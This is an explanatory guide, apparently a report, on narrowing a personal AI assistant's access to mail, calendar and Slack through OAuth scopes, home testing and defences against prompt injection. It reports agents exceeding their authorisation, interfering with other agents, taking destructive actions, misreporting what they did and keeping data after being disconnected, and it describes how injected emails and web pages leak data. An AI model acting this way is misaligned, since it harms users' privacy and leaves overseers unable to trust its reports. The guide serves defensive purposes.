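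| Access only the minimum data necessary | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| First state what the user is asking for | 1.74 | 0.96 |
| If the request is ambiguous, ask one question | 1.09 | 0.74 |

The exact list works best, but someone has to know in advance which tools each request needs. When the researchers added spare tools to the list, the models' use of them rose roughly in proportion to the number added. Maya's list lets the assistant read in three services every morning, so it restricts the kinds of action well but hardly restricts how much the assistant reads. Asking a question scored poorly on completion partly because nobody answered the questions, and the benchmark then counted the needed tools as missing.

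The same team's remedy, SelfAudit, is a longer prompt that has the model list the tools it plans to call, point to the words in the request that justify each one, remove the calls it can't justify and then run the rest. With this prompt, four models fetched 43% fewer unnecessary categories of personal data on moderate and vague requests, but the share of needed tools they called also fell, from 0.94 to 0.89.

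Most of the improvement comes from removing calls. When the models only had to justify their calls, the excess grew by 9%, apparently because a model can find a reason for almost anything. One sentence telling the model to call only tools that the user's exact words strictly require lowered the tool-count ratio by 24%, almost as much as the 26% from the full procedure. Maya could easily add such a sentence. Nobody has shown that it also prevents unwanted emails or deletions, since OVERACT contains only tools that look things up.

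In AuthorizationBench, the breach rate was lower in runs where the agent asked the user something before completing the task (14.0%) than in the others (21.6%). The association remains after adjusting for model, harness, reasoning effort and domain. But asking may not be the cause, since an agent that notices a boundary may be more likely both to ask about it and to respect it. The simulated user also never tired of questions or approved a forbidden step by mistake.

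In 214 of the 313 runs that contained both a breach and a question, the agent asked only after its first breach. Telling an assistant to ask is therefore less reliable than having the harness show an approval prompt, which appears whether or not the model asks.

Choosing a newer model may help, but the evidence is mixed. In Kanchi's experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never interfered with the other agent in a combined 100 runs. Some of those runs used a set-up in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 interfered nine times out of ten. But harm or fairness came up in about 88% of the newer models' refusals, and the limits of their assignment in only about 28%. A model that refuses mainly to avoid harm might still archive 800 newsletters, because doing so harms nobody. Opus 5.5 also showed signs of recognising that it was in a test.

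OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It had planned to release the model in October. The model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of whether a model follows instructions and intended goals, according to Helsinki Times' *OpenAI cancels new model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It carried on with some tasks without asking permission, and it didn't always report accurately what it had done.

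Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had improved on "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. The threshold model would predict this conflict. If training penalises a model for stopping short, it makes omission count for more, which lowers τ and lets more doubtful actions through. OpenAI will look for the root cause and use training that rewards the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The press reports give no breach rates, so the model cannot be compared with those in AuthorizationBench.

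Models already in use have related problems. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, the GPT-5.6 Sol system card (OpenAI's account of the model's tests and known risks) warns that the model can go beyond the user's intent and take destructive actions that the task doesn't call for. OpenAI attributes this to overeagerness and to treating actions as permitted unless the user has explicitly and unambiguously forbidden them, which is a good reason to name deletion in the instruction. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in simulations, the UK AI Security Institute found more unauthorised attacks on software suppliers by GPT-6 Astra than by GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Those were security tests, so they are weak evidence of how the model handles someone's mailbox.

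A check outside the model had the largest effect. In Kanchi's simulation with two competing incidents, it was possible for both agents to meet their deadlines. Without any check, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs, and those on DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 24. The other agent missed its deadline in 15 of the Claude runs and 14 of the DeepSeek runs. With the rule-based monitor, there was no interference with either model, and the other agent never missed its deadline.

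The drop in missed deadlines is the more informative result, because the monitor still let agents exaggerate the severity of their own incidents. A few did, but none caused the other agent to miss a deadline. When a smaller model judged each action instead, one exaggeration caused a missed deadline.

### Testing one's own assistant

Published rates come from other people's tasks and harnesses. Maya can measure her own assistant's rate if her test is closer to real use than Yue's toy inbox was. She first uses her list to decide which changes to the account count as a breach, and then proceeds as follows.

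1. She opens a second Google account and a separate Slack workspace, and fills both with contacts whose addresses she controls. Anything that the assistant sends then reaches only her.
2. She connects the same assistant, with the same settings and the same permissions as on her real accounts, including those for sending and deleting. With a read-only token, she would be testing the token.
3. She copies in several thousand messages, including long threads. If an email takes up 500 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and the context window holds 200,000, about 400 emails fill it. A test mailbox with 50 would never show what happens after that.
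4. She plants temptations: a client who demands confirmation by noon, a colleague who claims that Maya has already agreed, a finished draft that only needs sending, and an old note that lets the assistant answer Tom without asking.
5. She gives her instruction once, at the start, and keeps the session going for as long as she would in real use. At least some runs should continue until the harness has compacted the context.
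6. After each run, she compares the account with its earlier state, including sent mail, the trash, labels, unread marks, the calendar and Slack. The assistant's own report isn't enough, as the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra showed. She then restores the account and starts a new session.

A clean result means less than it seems to. If the assistant breaches the limit with probability p in each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

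p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Runs without a breach | Upper 95% bound on the breach rate | Chance of at least one breach in 20 tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |

Thirty runs would take Maya a weekend or more, and even if none had a breach, the true breach rate could still be near 10%. That is close to the best result in AuthorizationBench. At 10.5% per task, the chance of at least one breach in 20 independent tasks is 1 − 0.895²⁰, or about 89%.

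The 89% figure for 20 similar mornings assumes that breaches are independent. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of their tasks three times in every configuration, and 24.3% of the combinations of task and configuration had a breach in at least one of the three runs. If breaches occurred independently at the benchmark's overall rate of 19.2%, the figure would be about 47%. Evidently agents breach limits repeatedly on some tasks and never on others. The 89% may therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether Maya's routine includes a task that causes repeated breaches. She would also learn less from 30 runs on one inbox than from 30 runs on different ones. She should test different situations that might tempt the assistant to exceed her limits and repeat each a few times, since one run without a breach doesn't show that a situation is safe.

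Suppose that in 30 varied runs the assistant never sends or deletes anything without permission, but marks messages as read in two of them. The best estimate of how often it makes that error is about 7%, with an upper bound near 20%. Maya can tighten the wording and test again, or accept the error, because the summary already lists the messages that need an answer. She would also have to repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model or the harness, since a newer model can do worse, as GPT-6.1 Astra did compared with the model before it.

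Deletion is different, because one breach can permanently delete some of her mail. Even a 1% breach rate gives a 92% chance of at least one breach over 250 working mornings. She would need about 14,600 runs without a breach to be 95% confident that the chance of one over a year is below 5%. No private user will do that many, so she decides to look for credentials that don't permit deletion.

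## Choosing the narrowest access that Google, Microsoft and Slack offer

Under Maya's list, the assistant may read, write drafts and apply labels, must ask her before anything reaches another person, and may not delete anything. A credential can enforce only some of these limits, because the providers decide which actions each scope includes. For example, the Gmail scope that permits creating drafts also permits sending mail.

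### What each scope allows

Google publishes the Gmail scopes with a short description of each, and *Class CalendarService.ScopeConstants* does the same for Google Calendar. Outlook and Teams share one programming interface, Microsoft Graph, and Microsoft lists its permissions in a single reference. Slack has separate scopes for reading each type of conversation and another for posting.

| Service | Read only | Draft | Send, post or invite | Allowed beyond the name |
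|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | `gmail.readonly` | `gmail.compose` | `gmail.send` | `gmail.readonly` also shows settings; `gmail.compose` also sends |
| Google Calendar | `calendar.events.readonly` | None | `calendar.events` | Both cover all the user's calendars; editing includes inviting guests |
| Outlook mail | `Mail.Read` | `Mail.ReadWrite` | `Mail.Send` | `Mail.ReadWrite` also deletes mail; `Mail.Send` also saves a copy to Sent Items |
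| Outlook calendar | `Calendars.Read` | None | `Calendars.ReadWrite` | Editing includes deleting events and inviting guests |
| Slack | `channels:history` for public channels; `groups:history`, `im:history` and `mpim:history` for private ones and direct messages | None | `chat:write` | `chat:write` also edits and deletes messages |
| Teams | `Chat.Read` for chats; `ChannelMessage.Read.All` for channels | None | `Chat.ReadWrite` for chats; `ChannelMessage.Send` for channels | `Chat.ReadWrite` also reads the user's chats |

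Some reading scopes are narrower still. `gmail.metadata` shows labels and headers but no message text, and Outlook's `Mail.ReadBasic` leaves out the text and attachments. Neither would work for Maya, because her assistant could hardly tell from a subject line whether a message needs an answer. For her calendar, Google's *CalendarScopes* lists one scope that shows only the events on calendars she owns and another that shows only when she is free or busy. The scope for owned calendars is enough for a summary of her day, and with it the assistant can't see calendars that colleagues share with her.

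Neither Google nor Microsoft has a separate permission for creating events with guests. An app with `Calendars.ReadWrite` but not `Mail.Send` can therefore make Outlook send an invitation by email.

Permission to change settings can also let an assistant send mail indirectly, and a morning summary doesn't require it. Microsoft says `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite` does not include permission to send mail, but it covers automatic replies and inbox rules, both of which can make Outlook send messages later. The Gmail equivalent, `gmail.settings.basic`, covers filters.

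### The missing draft scope in Gmail

According to Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes*, a help page for developers, `gmail.compose` lets an app create, read, update and delete drafts, and send messages and drafts. No Gmail scope allows drafting without sending, so Maya can't use a scope to enforce "draft but do not send".

According to Google's documentation, an app needs `gmail.compose`, `gmail.modify` or the full-mailbox scope to send an existing draft. An app with only `gmail.send` can send new messages but not existing drafts. No Gmail scope lets an app write drafts without also letting it send them. That makes sense for an ordinary mail program, where the same person writes and sends the draft. It suits an assistant badly, because software writes the draft and a person is supposed to decide whether to send it.

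Labels have a similar problem. `gmail.labels` lets an app create, rename and delete labels, but the app needs `gmail.modify` to attach one to a message. That scope allows every read and write operation except permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. To let the assistant add a harmless "AI" label, Maya would also have to let it send mail and move her whole inbox to the trash.

If she wants drafts in Gmail anyway, `gmail.readonly` with `gmail.compose` is better than `gmail.modify`. With that pair, the assistant can send mail and delete drafts, but it can't trash or relabel the messages she has received.

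The simplest way around the missing scope is to keep drafts out of Gmail. The assistant writes its suggested reply in the morning summary, and Maya copies it into her answer if she likes it. This takes a few seconds per message, but it makes a wrong address less likely because she presses "reply" on the original message herself.

A less obvious option, `gmail.insert`, lets an assistant add messages to the mailbox without sending them, so it could leave suggested replies there as ordinary messages. But it could also insert a message that seems to come from a client, and Maya might act on it. A policy gateway is a better way to restore drafting, since it can hold the wider token itself and block sending.

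### Whether Outlook does better

Microsoft's permissions handle drafts better because they separate drafting from sending. `Mail.ReadWrite` lets an app create, read, update and delete mail, but sending requires `Mail.Send`, so a user can let an assistant write drafts without letting it send them. *Outlook Semantic MCP*, Unique's documentation for a commercial connector, describes using `Mail.ReadWrite` to create drafts that the user then sends from Outlook.

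But `Mail.ReadWrite` lets an assistant delete mail, which Maya has ruled out, though it doesn't allow sending. Gmail's reading and drafting scopes would let it send mail but not delete received messages. The Outlook permission is probably safer for most people, because they can often recover deleted mail but can't take back an email that someone has read. People whose mailbox holds the only copy of important documents may prefer Gmail's scopes.

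`Mail.ReadWrite` also lets an app change messages that have already arrived, including their subject, text and recipients. Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026) announces that, from 31 December 2026, apps will need one of the new `Mail-Advanced` permissions to make such changes, and these require an administrator's consent. `Mail.ReadWrite` will still allow apps to edit drafts, so an assistant could change the recipients of a draft that the user wrote, and the user might send it without checking again.

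### Limits that no mail scope expresses

Maya might prefer limits such as "only mail from this client", "only this week" or "send only to Tom", but none of the scopes in the table provides them. According to Microsoft's *Permissions overview*, the name of a Graph permission consists of a resource, an operation and a constraint. In `Mail.Read.Shared`, for example, the constraint `Shared` extends access to mail that other people share with the user. Microsoft offers no constraint for a sender, a date or a recipient.

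Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, trace this to the design of OAuth, the protocol these services use to issue access tokens. They distinguish an operator, such as "transfer money", from an operation, which also includes the details, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". A scope covers an operator, so the bank never learns the amount or recipient the user had in mind. They argue that finer scopes can't solve this, because there are far too many possible combinations of recipients, amounts and dates. Some values also depend on earlier results, as in "transfer a quarter of my balance".

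Least privilege is the principle that software should have only the access its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that, for an agent, this principle has to cover the recipient, the object and the amount as well as the choice of tool.

The argument about combinations is convincing for limits on recipients and amounts, but weaker for limits on stored items, because Google already offers some. The `drive.file` scope for Google Drive covers only files that the user opens or creates with the app. Some Gmail scopes for add-ons, which are programs that run inside Gmail, allow access only while the user is interacting with the add-on. Those scopes wouldn't work for a summary that the assistant prepares before Maya sits down. But a scope for messages under a single Gmail label seems technically possible and would solve much of her problem.

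### Other ways into the account

Maya can also give an assistant access without a scoped token for her own account. Some of these methods remove every limit, while others allow limits that scopes can't set.

| Way in | What the assistant can do | Limits the user can set | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| App password with IMAP | Read, change, delete and send mail | None | The password has no scopes |
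| Logged-in browser | Almost anything the user can do on the site | None at the service | It includes settings and often other services |
| Gmail delegation | Read, send and delete mail | None | No read-only level |
| Exchange delegation | Whatever the owner or administrator grants | One folder, read-only, or no sending | Mostly for work accounts |
| Separate account | Read what the user shares and act under its own name | Read-only access to a calendar | It can still write to people from its own address |
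| Forwarded copy of selected mail | Read and change the copies | One sender, from a chosen day on | It lacks older mail, and the copies stay in a second account |
| Read-only calendar feed | Read events | One calendar | Anyone with the link can read it |

IMAP is an older protocol for fetching and organising mail, and SMTP is used to send it. A program can sign in to use them with an app password, a code that replaces the account's normal password. If it uses OAuth instead, it still has to request the broadest Gmail scope, which Google's *Restricted Scopes* lists as covering any use of IMAP, SMTP or POP3. IMAP has a read-only mode, but it only applies if the program selects it, so it doesn't protect Maya from a program that opens her mail in read-write mode.

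Exchange, Microsoft's mail system for organisations, separates the right to open a mailbox from the right to send as its owner. It also lets owners share a single folder read-only. No scope can limit an assistant to one sender's mail by itself, but an Outlook user can do so by setting up a rule that moves one client's mail into a folder and sharing that folder read-only with the assistant's account. An app on that account with `Mail.Read.Shared` can then read the client's messages but nothing else in the user's mailbox.

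Gmail users can get a similar result by forwarding. Maya creates a second account for the assistant, then sets up a filter herself to forward one client's mail there. If the assistant deletes a copy, the original stays in her mailbox. The filter only forwards new messages, so the assistant may miss the beginning of a conversation. If this is work mail, her employer's policy may forbid forwarding it.

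A separate account also makes it easier to see who did what, because the assistant's emails come from its own address. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns organisations that an agent without a managed identity and narrowly assigned roles may access or change sensitive data beyond what they intended. For private users, a separate account still needs narrow scopes. The separate account keeps the assistant from damaging Maya's mailbox, but with broad scopes it can still email her clients from its own address.

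The simplest way to give a program read-only access to a Google Calendar is to use the calendar's secret address. The program can fetch events from this address but can't change them. The address works without a token, so Maya has to treat it like a password and reset it if it leaks.

### Why there may be no smallest set of scopes

The advice to choose the narrowest access works only if one option is narrower than the rest. Suppose Maya asks the assistant to find typing errors in her Gmail drafts and list them in the chat. The assistant only needs to read the drafts, and either of two scopes allows that.

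| Operation | `gmail.readonly` | `gmail.compose` |
|---|---|---|
| Read drafts | Yes | Yes |
| Read received mail | Yes | No |
| Change or delete drafts | No | Yes |
| Send mail | No | Yes |

`gmail.compose` is the smaller grant if Maya mainly worries about the privacy of her mail, and `gmail.readonly` is smaller if she worries about the assistant sending unwanted emails. Neither scope contains the other, and she can't remove permissions from either one.

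Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, gives this problem a general form. (The author is not the Xu of the MASDRIFT study.) Let M(s) be the set of operations that scope s authorises. A grant F is a set of scopes, and its authority footprint is

A(F) = the union of M(s) over all scopes s in F.

The grant is sufficient for a task T if T ⊆ A(F). It is minimal if no other sufficient grant has a footprint strictly inside A(F). When a task has several minimal grants, none of their footprints contains another. Xu calls such a collection an antichain. For Maya's drafts, T contains only "read drafts", and the antichain is the two scopes in the table.

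Xu used the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish to compute how often a task has no single smallest grant. The share was between 29.8% and 33.3% on Microsoft Graph, depending on the type of access, and 3.2% on Google. Minimal grants for the same task can differ widely in what they allow. For editing a message in a Teams channel, one allows 6 operations and another allows 265. Xu generated the tasks from the tables and did not use requests from real users, so the percentages don't show how often Maya would face such a choice.

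Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, present software that chooses the permissions for each request. It sits between the agent and the services, holds the credentials and starts with no permissions. When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope calculates the smallest set of scopes that covers it and asks the user to approve them. It treats the calculation as an integer program, a type of optimisation problem in which each scope is either in or out. A basic version is

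minimise Σ c_s x_s, so that for every operation o in the task, Σ x_s ≥ 1 over the scopes s that authorise o.

Here x_s is 1 if the software selects scope s and 0 otherwise, and c_s is the penalty that its designers assign to that scope. In the example with the drafts, the condition requires at least one scope that can read drafts, and the program chooses among them by penalty. If the penalty is the number of operations that change something, the program selects `gmail.readonly`, which has none. If it is the amount of private mail exposed, the program selects `gmail.compose`. The program always returns an answer, but the answer depends on how the designers judged risk when they set the penalties. Xu notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their optimum is unique.

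The calculation is still useful. When Zhu and colleagues had language models choose the permissions instead, proprietary models found the smallest set for 70% to 83% of requests and open-source models for 20% to 34%. Their solver also found six real connector deployments with more access than they needed. But MiniScope can't restrict access more finely than the provider's scopes allow. It doesn't stop extra calls within a scope the user has already approved, so once Maya approves `gmail.compose` for a draft, it would also let the assistant send an email.

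Google and Microsoft both treat reading as a greater risk than sending. Google places `gmail.readonly` in its strictest category, "restricted", and `gmail.send` in the milder category "sensitive". Microsoft requires an administrator's consent before an app can read Teams channel messages for a user, but not before it posts them. This is reasonable if the companies mainly want to stop apps from collecting data. Maya's rule about asking before sending reflects a different concern, so the companies' rankings don't settle which access is narrowest for her purposes.

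Microsoft also gives almost every permission a privilege level from 1 to 4. Xu found that in the two main types of access, the competing grants had the same level in 67.4% and 74.4% of pairs. In one pair, both grants were at level 4, although one reached 355 endpoints (addresses that an app can call) and the other reached 11.

Xu compares grants by four measures: how many operations they allow, how many of those change something, how many services they reach, and whether they include administrative functions. For 28.7% of the incomparable pairs on Google, two of these measures gave opposite rankings. The drafts example has the same conflict, because `gmail.readonly` allows more operations than `gmail.compose` but doesn't let an app change any mail. None of the measures accounts for how private the data is.

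An assistant shouldn't choose which access to request for its user. In one of Xu's tests, six frontier models chose among grants that were all sufficient, and 99.0% of their choices were minimal. But in 22.1% of cases, another grant was at least as good as the chosen one on all four measures and better on at least one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the access, which seems right as long as the list is short and in plain language.

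Maya's morning summary doesn't have this problem in Gmail. `gmail.readonly` is the narrowest scope that lets an outside app read the text of all her messages.

### What Rich Authorization Requests would add

OAuth Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of the protocol published in 2023 as RFC 9396, lets an app request more specific access. The app sends a structured field named `authorization_details`, and the service can show its contents to the user for approval. A request for one client's mail might look like this:

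```json
{
  "type": "mail_access",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "sender": "client@example.com",
  "received_after": "2026-10-01"
}
```

The standard provides the field and a few common elements such as `type` and `actions`. Each service has to define the rest, so the sender and date elements here are invented. Google, Microsoft and Slack document named scopes for access to mail, calendars and messages but don't appear to offer such details, so Maya can't rely on the standard with any of them for now.

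Sharma and colleagues doubt that it would be enough, because an app would still need a separate authorisation for each call with its own details, and users would end up confirming every step. This is a serious objection for sending mail, where the recipients and text differ each time, but it matters less for reading, since Maya knows the client's address in advance and could approve it once.

Their own proposal, PAuth, derives the authorisation from the task. Each service uses a language model to translate the user's request into the calls it should expect, and asks the user about any others. In their tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls. But they built the benchmark themselves and assume that the user's request is unambiguous. A request such as "Tell me what needs an answer" is far less precise than one for a bank transfer. *Authorization Architectures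 for Tool-Using AI Agents* also raises the problem of ambiguity, and adds that a manipulated prompt may request more than the user intended.

### Maya's choice

Maya compares four sets of scopes. Apart from the original set, all of them give the assistant read-only access to Google Calendar and Slack.

| Gmail scopes | Permitted actions, out of ten | What the assistant can do in Gmail |
|---|---|---|
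| Original connection | 10 | Search, read, draft, send, label, delete |
| `gmail.readonly` | 4 | Search, read |
| `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose` | 6 | Search, read, draft, send |
| `gmail.modify` | 8 | Search, read, draft, send, label, delete |

Read-only scopes leave the assistant with four actions, all of which she has authorised from the start. There is therefore no permission gap in the types of action it can take, although it may still do harm through what it reads. Adding `gmail.compose` lets the assistant create drafts again, but also lets it send email.

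She chooses the read-only scopes. Her instruction had allowed drafts and labels, so she changes that sentence to "Write suggested replies in the summary" and gives up the labels. For now she sends emails, posts in Slack and creates events herself. The credential also prevents the assistant from marking her emails as read, because it doesn't allow changes to labels.

She may not find this choice on the consent screen. Zhu and colleagues describe how connectors for assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude present users with a predefined set of permissions to approve. Google sometimes lets users untick individual permissions, but a connector may not work without the ones they untick. If hers doesn't, she needs a different connector, such as gog, which has a read-only option.

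### Checking what the token can do

Maya shouldn't assume that the new connection is read-only just because she chose that setting. She can check it in five steps.

1. She removes the old connection before creating the new one. Google tells developers who switch to narrower scopes to revoke the existing token and ask for consent again, which produces a new token with only the new scopes. In Slack, reconnecting an app can add scopes to the ones it already has.
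2. She looks up the scopes. Her Google account's page on third-party connections describes them in words. If she has the token itself, Google's tokeninfo service returns the exact list. Slack includes it in the `x-oauth-scopes` header of its responses, and Microsoft's tokens for work accounts usually carry it in a field named `scp`. She shouldn't paste a token into an unfamiliar website, because anyone who has it can use it.
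3. She makes a call that should work, such as a mail search. If this fails too, the token may have expired, and later refusals would prove nothing about its scopes.
4. She attempts every forbidden action on a harmless target. She sends an email to her own second address, creates a draft, labels and trashes a test message, invites her second address to an event, and posts a Slack message to herself.
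5. She reads the error from the service. Gmail returns status 403 with a message about insufficient authentication scopes. Microsoft Graph also uses 403, while Slack returns the error `missing_scope`.

The test counts only if the request reaches the service. If Maya asks the assistant to send an email and it declines, she has tested the model, not the token. She can check the harness's log to see whether the connector made the call, or run the connector's command herself.

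A settings file can also be wrong about what access a connector has. In *Gmail API "Request had insufficient authentication scopes"*, a post on a Google developer forum, a user's token file listed the scope for the whole mailbox, yet Gmail refused to send an email because of missing scopes. One likely explanation is that the user changed the list after Google issued the token. It would be more dangerous for Maya if the file listed `gmail.readonly` while the connector still used an older token that can send email.

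## What an assistant with read-only access can still do

In Maya's checks, Gmail and Google Calendar block every attempt to change something, but her test message in Slack goes through. Her Slack connector requests a fixed set of permissions that includes `chat:write`, so the assistant can read her mail and also post in her team's channels.

A read-only mail token doesn't limit what the assistant does with the text after reading it. A message may contain a code that the assistant could use to get into another account. The assistant may also send private text elsewhere through a second tool, or read and keep far more of it than it needs for a morning summary.

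### Login codes and reset links

Many websites let people reset a forgotten password through a link or code sent by email, and anyone who can read the mailbox can use it. An assistant with `gmail.readonly` and a web browser can therefore request a reset for one of Maya's accounts, read the email and choose a new password. Google receives only a request to read a message, which the token allows.

In Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity security company Descope, puts email first among the things people should be careful about giving an agent. He warns that an agent could reset banking and shopping passwords. His company sells protection against such problems. Many banks require confirmation on the customer's phone, but for shops, forums and subscriptions, control of the mailbox is often enough to reset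 a password.

According to Libero's *Un nuovo assistente AI può vedere schermo, tastiera, posizione e messaggi*, at least one assistant has taken verification codes from incoming emails on its own and used them to complete sign-ups on other sites. The assistant, Instinct, is made by the start-up Spear Street Technology and carries out errands that users text to it. The reports come from early trials, so they don't establish how often this happens. Whether it was a breach also depends on what the user had asked for. Fetching the code was part of the task if they had told Instinct to open an account, but went well beyond it if they had connected their mail only for summaries. Gmail can't distinguish the two cases, because both look like ordinary reading.

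Some developers protect passwords better than reset codes. Meta says its assistant Muse never sees the login details a user enters, according to TechRadar's *I tried Meta’s new Muse AI agent*. Separate storage holds them and inserts them into the browser when needed. But if a reset code arrives as ordinary text in a mailbox the agent can read, it has no such protection, and hiding the password achieves little.

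### Prompt injection and the three conditions

Prompt injection lets an outsider direct the assistant. The model receives its standing instructions, Maya's request and the text of her emails as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give the user's words priority, but a model can still treat a sentence in an email as an instruction. CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* explains that the attacker doesn't have to break into an account or install malicious software. The attacker can instead put instructions in an email, document or web page that the assistant will read.

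The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. His *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. A read-only mail scope affects only the third.

| Condition | With `gmail.readonly` | Reason |
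|---|---|---|
| Private data | Remains | The assistant can read every message |
| Untrusted content | Remains | Anyone who knows Maya's address can put text in her inbox |
| A way to communicate outward | Removed for email only | The assistant can't send mail, but its other tools may reach outsiders |

According to *Agentic Email*, an essay on agents that handle mail, direct access to an email account meets all three conditions. That is true when the token can send mail, but with a read-only token, whether access meets the third condition depends on what else the user has connected.

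The scope still blocks some attacks completely. Bhargava's example is an email that tells the agent to forward every message to another address. If Maya's assistant obeyed, Gmail would refuse the request. The assistant also couldn't delete a password-reset email after using it, so Maya would at least have a chance to notice it.

But Willison counts almost any web request, including one that loads an image, as a way to leak data, because the request can carry information to the site that receives it. A link in the assistant's answer can do the same if the user clicks it. Maya's summary could therefore leak data when she clicks a link in it, even if the assistant has no tool for sending data.

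### Two leaks and their fixes

Willison recorded such a leak from September 2025, in which researchers got an office assistant from Salesforce, a maker of customer-management software, to reveal data about sales leads. Salesforce responded by limiting the assistant to trusted web addresses.

A tool that only reads web pages can leak data too. In July 2026, Willison described a test in which a web page got Claude to disclose the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it has since stopped Claude's web tool from following links in the pages it fetches.

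Both companies blocked a route by which data could leave. These fixes are more convincing than a promise of better training because they don't depend on the model recognising a malicious instruction. Willison found the same pattern in many earlier cases, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually in the same way. But a vendor can block these routes only within its own product. If Maya combines a mail connector from one company with a chat connector from another, neither company controls the combination.

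### How far models resist injection

Developers' own documents treat injection as a continuing problem. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, calls it a known risk and recommends restricting what an agent can do. Under the rule, as summarized in *Agents Rule of Two* by the software vendor Oso, an agent may have at most two of three abilities: to process untrustworthy inputs, to access sensitive systems or private data, and to change something or communicate externally.

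Meta's third property is broader than Willison's third condition because it also covers attacks that do damage without stealing anything, such as an injected instruction to delete Maya's mail. Oso objects that following the rule rigidly can make a product much less useful. Maya's case supports this, since an assistant that summarises her mail must have the first two properties and so can't have the third under the rule.

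Google also acknowledged the risk in Antigravity, its programming tool. In November 2025 it listed data theft through injection among the "known issues" it was working to fix, according to Willison. OpenAI has added a Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT, which restricts the product's contact with outside systems. It announced the mode in February 2026 and by July was rolling it out to free and paid personal accounts, as Willison noted. The mode suggests that OpenAI does not expect its models to recognise every attack.

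Independent tests point the same way, since injections also led agents past their limits in AuthorizationBench.

Some vendors sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in security. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker has a 64% chance of at least one success with 20 emails and a 92% chance with 50. Real attempts aren't independent, and the risk may be higher because an attacker can reuse any wording that works. A filter is still worth having against careless attackers, but it doesn't justify leaving all three conditions in place.

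### Reading more than the task needs

An assistant can also expose private data without an attacker. `gmail.readonly` doesn't limit how much an assistant can read, so the token it uses to read one email from this morning also gives it access to the whole archive. The OVERACT tests found that agents tend to look up more than they need, especially when the request is vague.

Users don't always know what they have connected. Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., found that Muse could read all his text messages, although he thought he had explicitly denied it access. According to Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*, a Meta executive replied that users have to opt in before the app copies their messages. Aten was certain he hadn't opted in, but argued that the design was bad even if he had clicked something by mistake. His argument holds either way, because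 people can't limit access they don't know about.

Disconnecting an account doesn't undo an assistant's earlier access to its data. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, says in *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that an agent with access to a credit card can read its entire transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen.

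In August 2026, Claire Vo disconnected Instinct from her Google account at 11 am, but it sent her a summary of her mail at 2 pm. When she asked how it had made the summary, it said it had kept earlier messages to search later. This is Vo's account, as retold in Al Bayan's *«إنستينكت».. مساعد شخصي ذكي أم حصان طروادة؟*. The AI Incident Database also treats the episode as use of stored mail, not as confirmed continued access to her account. Google apparently enforced the withdrawal correctly but had no control over the copy Instinct had kept.

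According to Al Bayan, Instinct says in its privacy policy of 17 November 2026 that after a user disconnects Google Workspace, it stops using and keeping data it obtained directly from there, unless the law requires otherwise. Data from other services may remain, including anything that has entered the chat history, and the user has to request its deletion separately. If Maya used Instinct, her Slack messages could therefore remain after the connection ended. It is less clear whether a morning summary that quotes her email would remain, since the assistant wrote it. Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?* advises users to wipe the agent's memory as well as disconnecting their accounts.

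### What the remedies cost

Each remedy removes one of the three conditions or takes the most dangerous material out of the mailbox.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No web or chat tool in the same session | Most ways of passing on what the assistant has read | The user looks things up and posts them herself | Links and images in the assistant's answer |
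| Excluded labels or senders | Reading the chosen messages | A filter or second account, and a list to maintain | Sensitive mail from a sender not on the list |
| Login codes and resets sent elsewhere | Use of the mailbox to open other accounts | Changing the settings of each account | Old passwords and other secrets in stored mail |
| Metadata-only access | Reading the text of messages | Useful summaries | Subject lines, senders and dates |

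Removing the web and chat tools protects most against injection, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a malicious email. It also removes much of what people like about these assistants. Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* describes connecting information across apps as their main strength. If a client asks Maya to meet at a restaurant, her assistant can check whether she is free, but it can't look up whether the restaurant is open.

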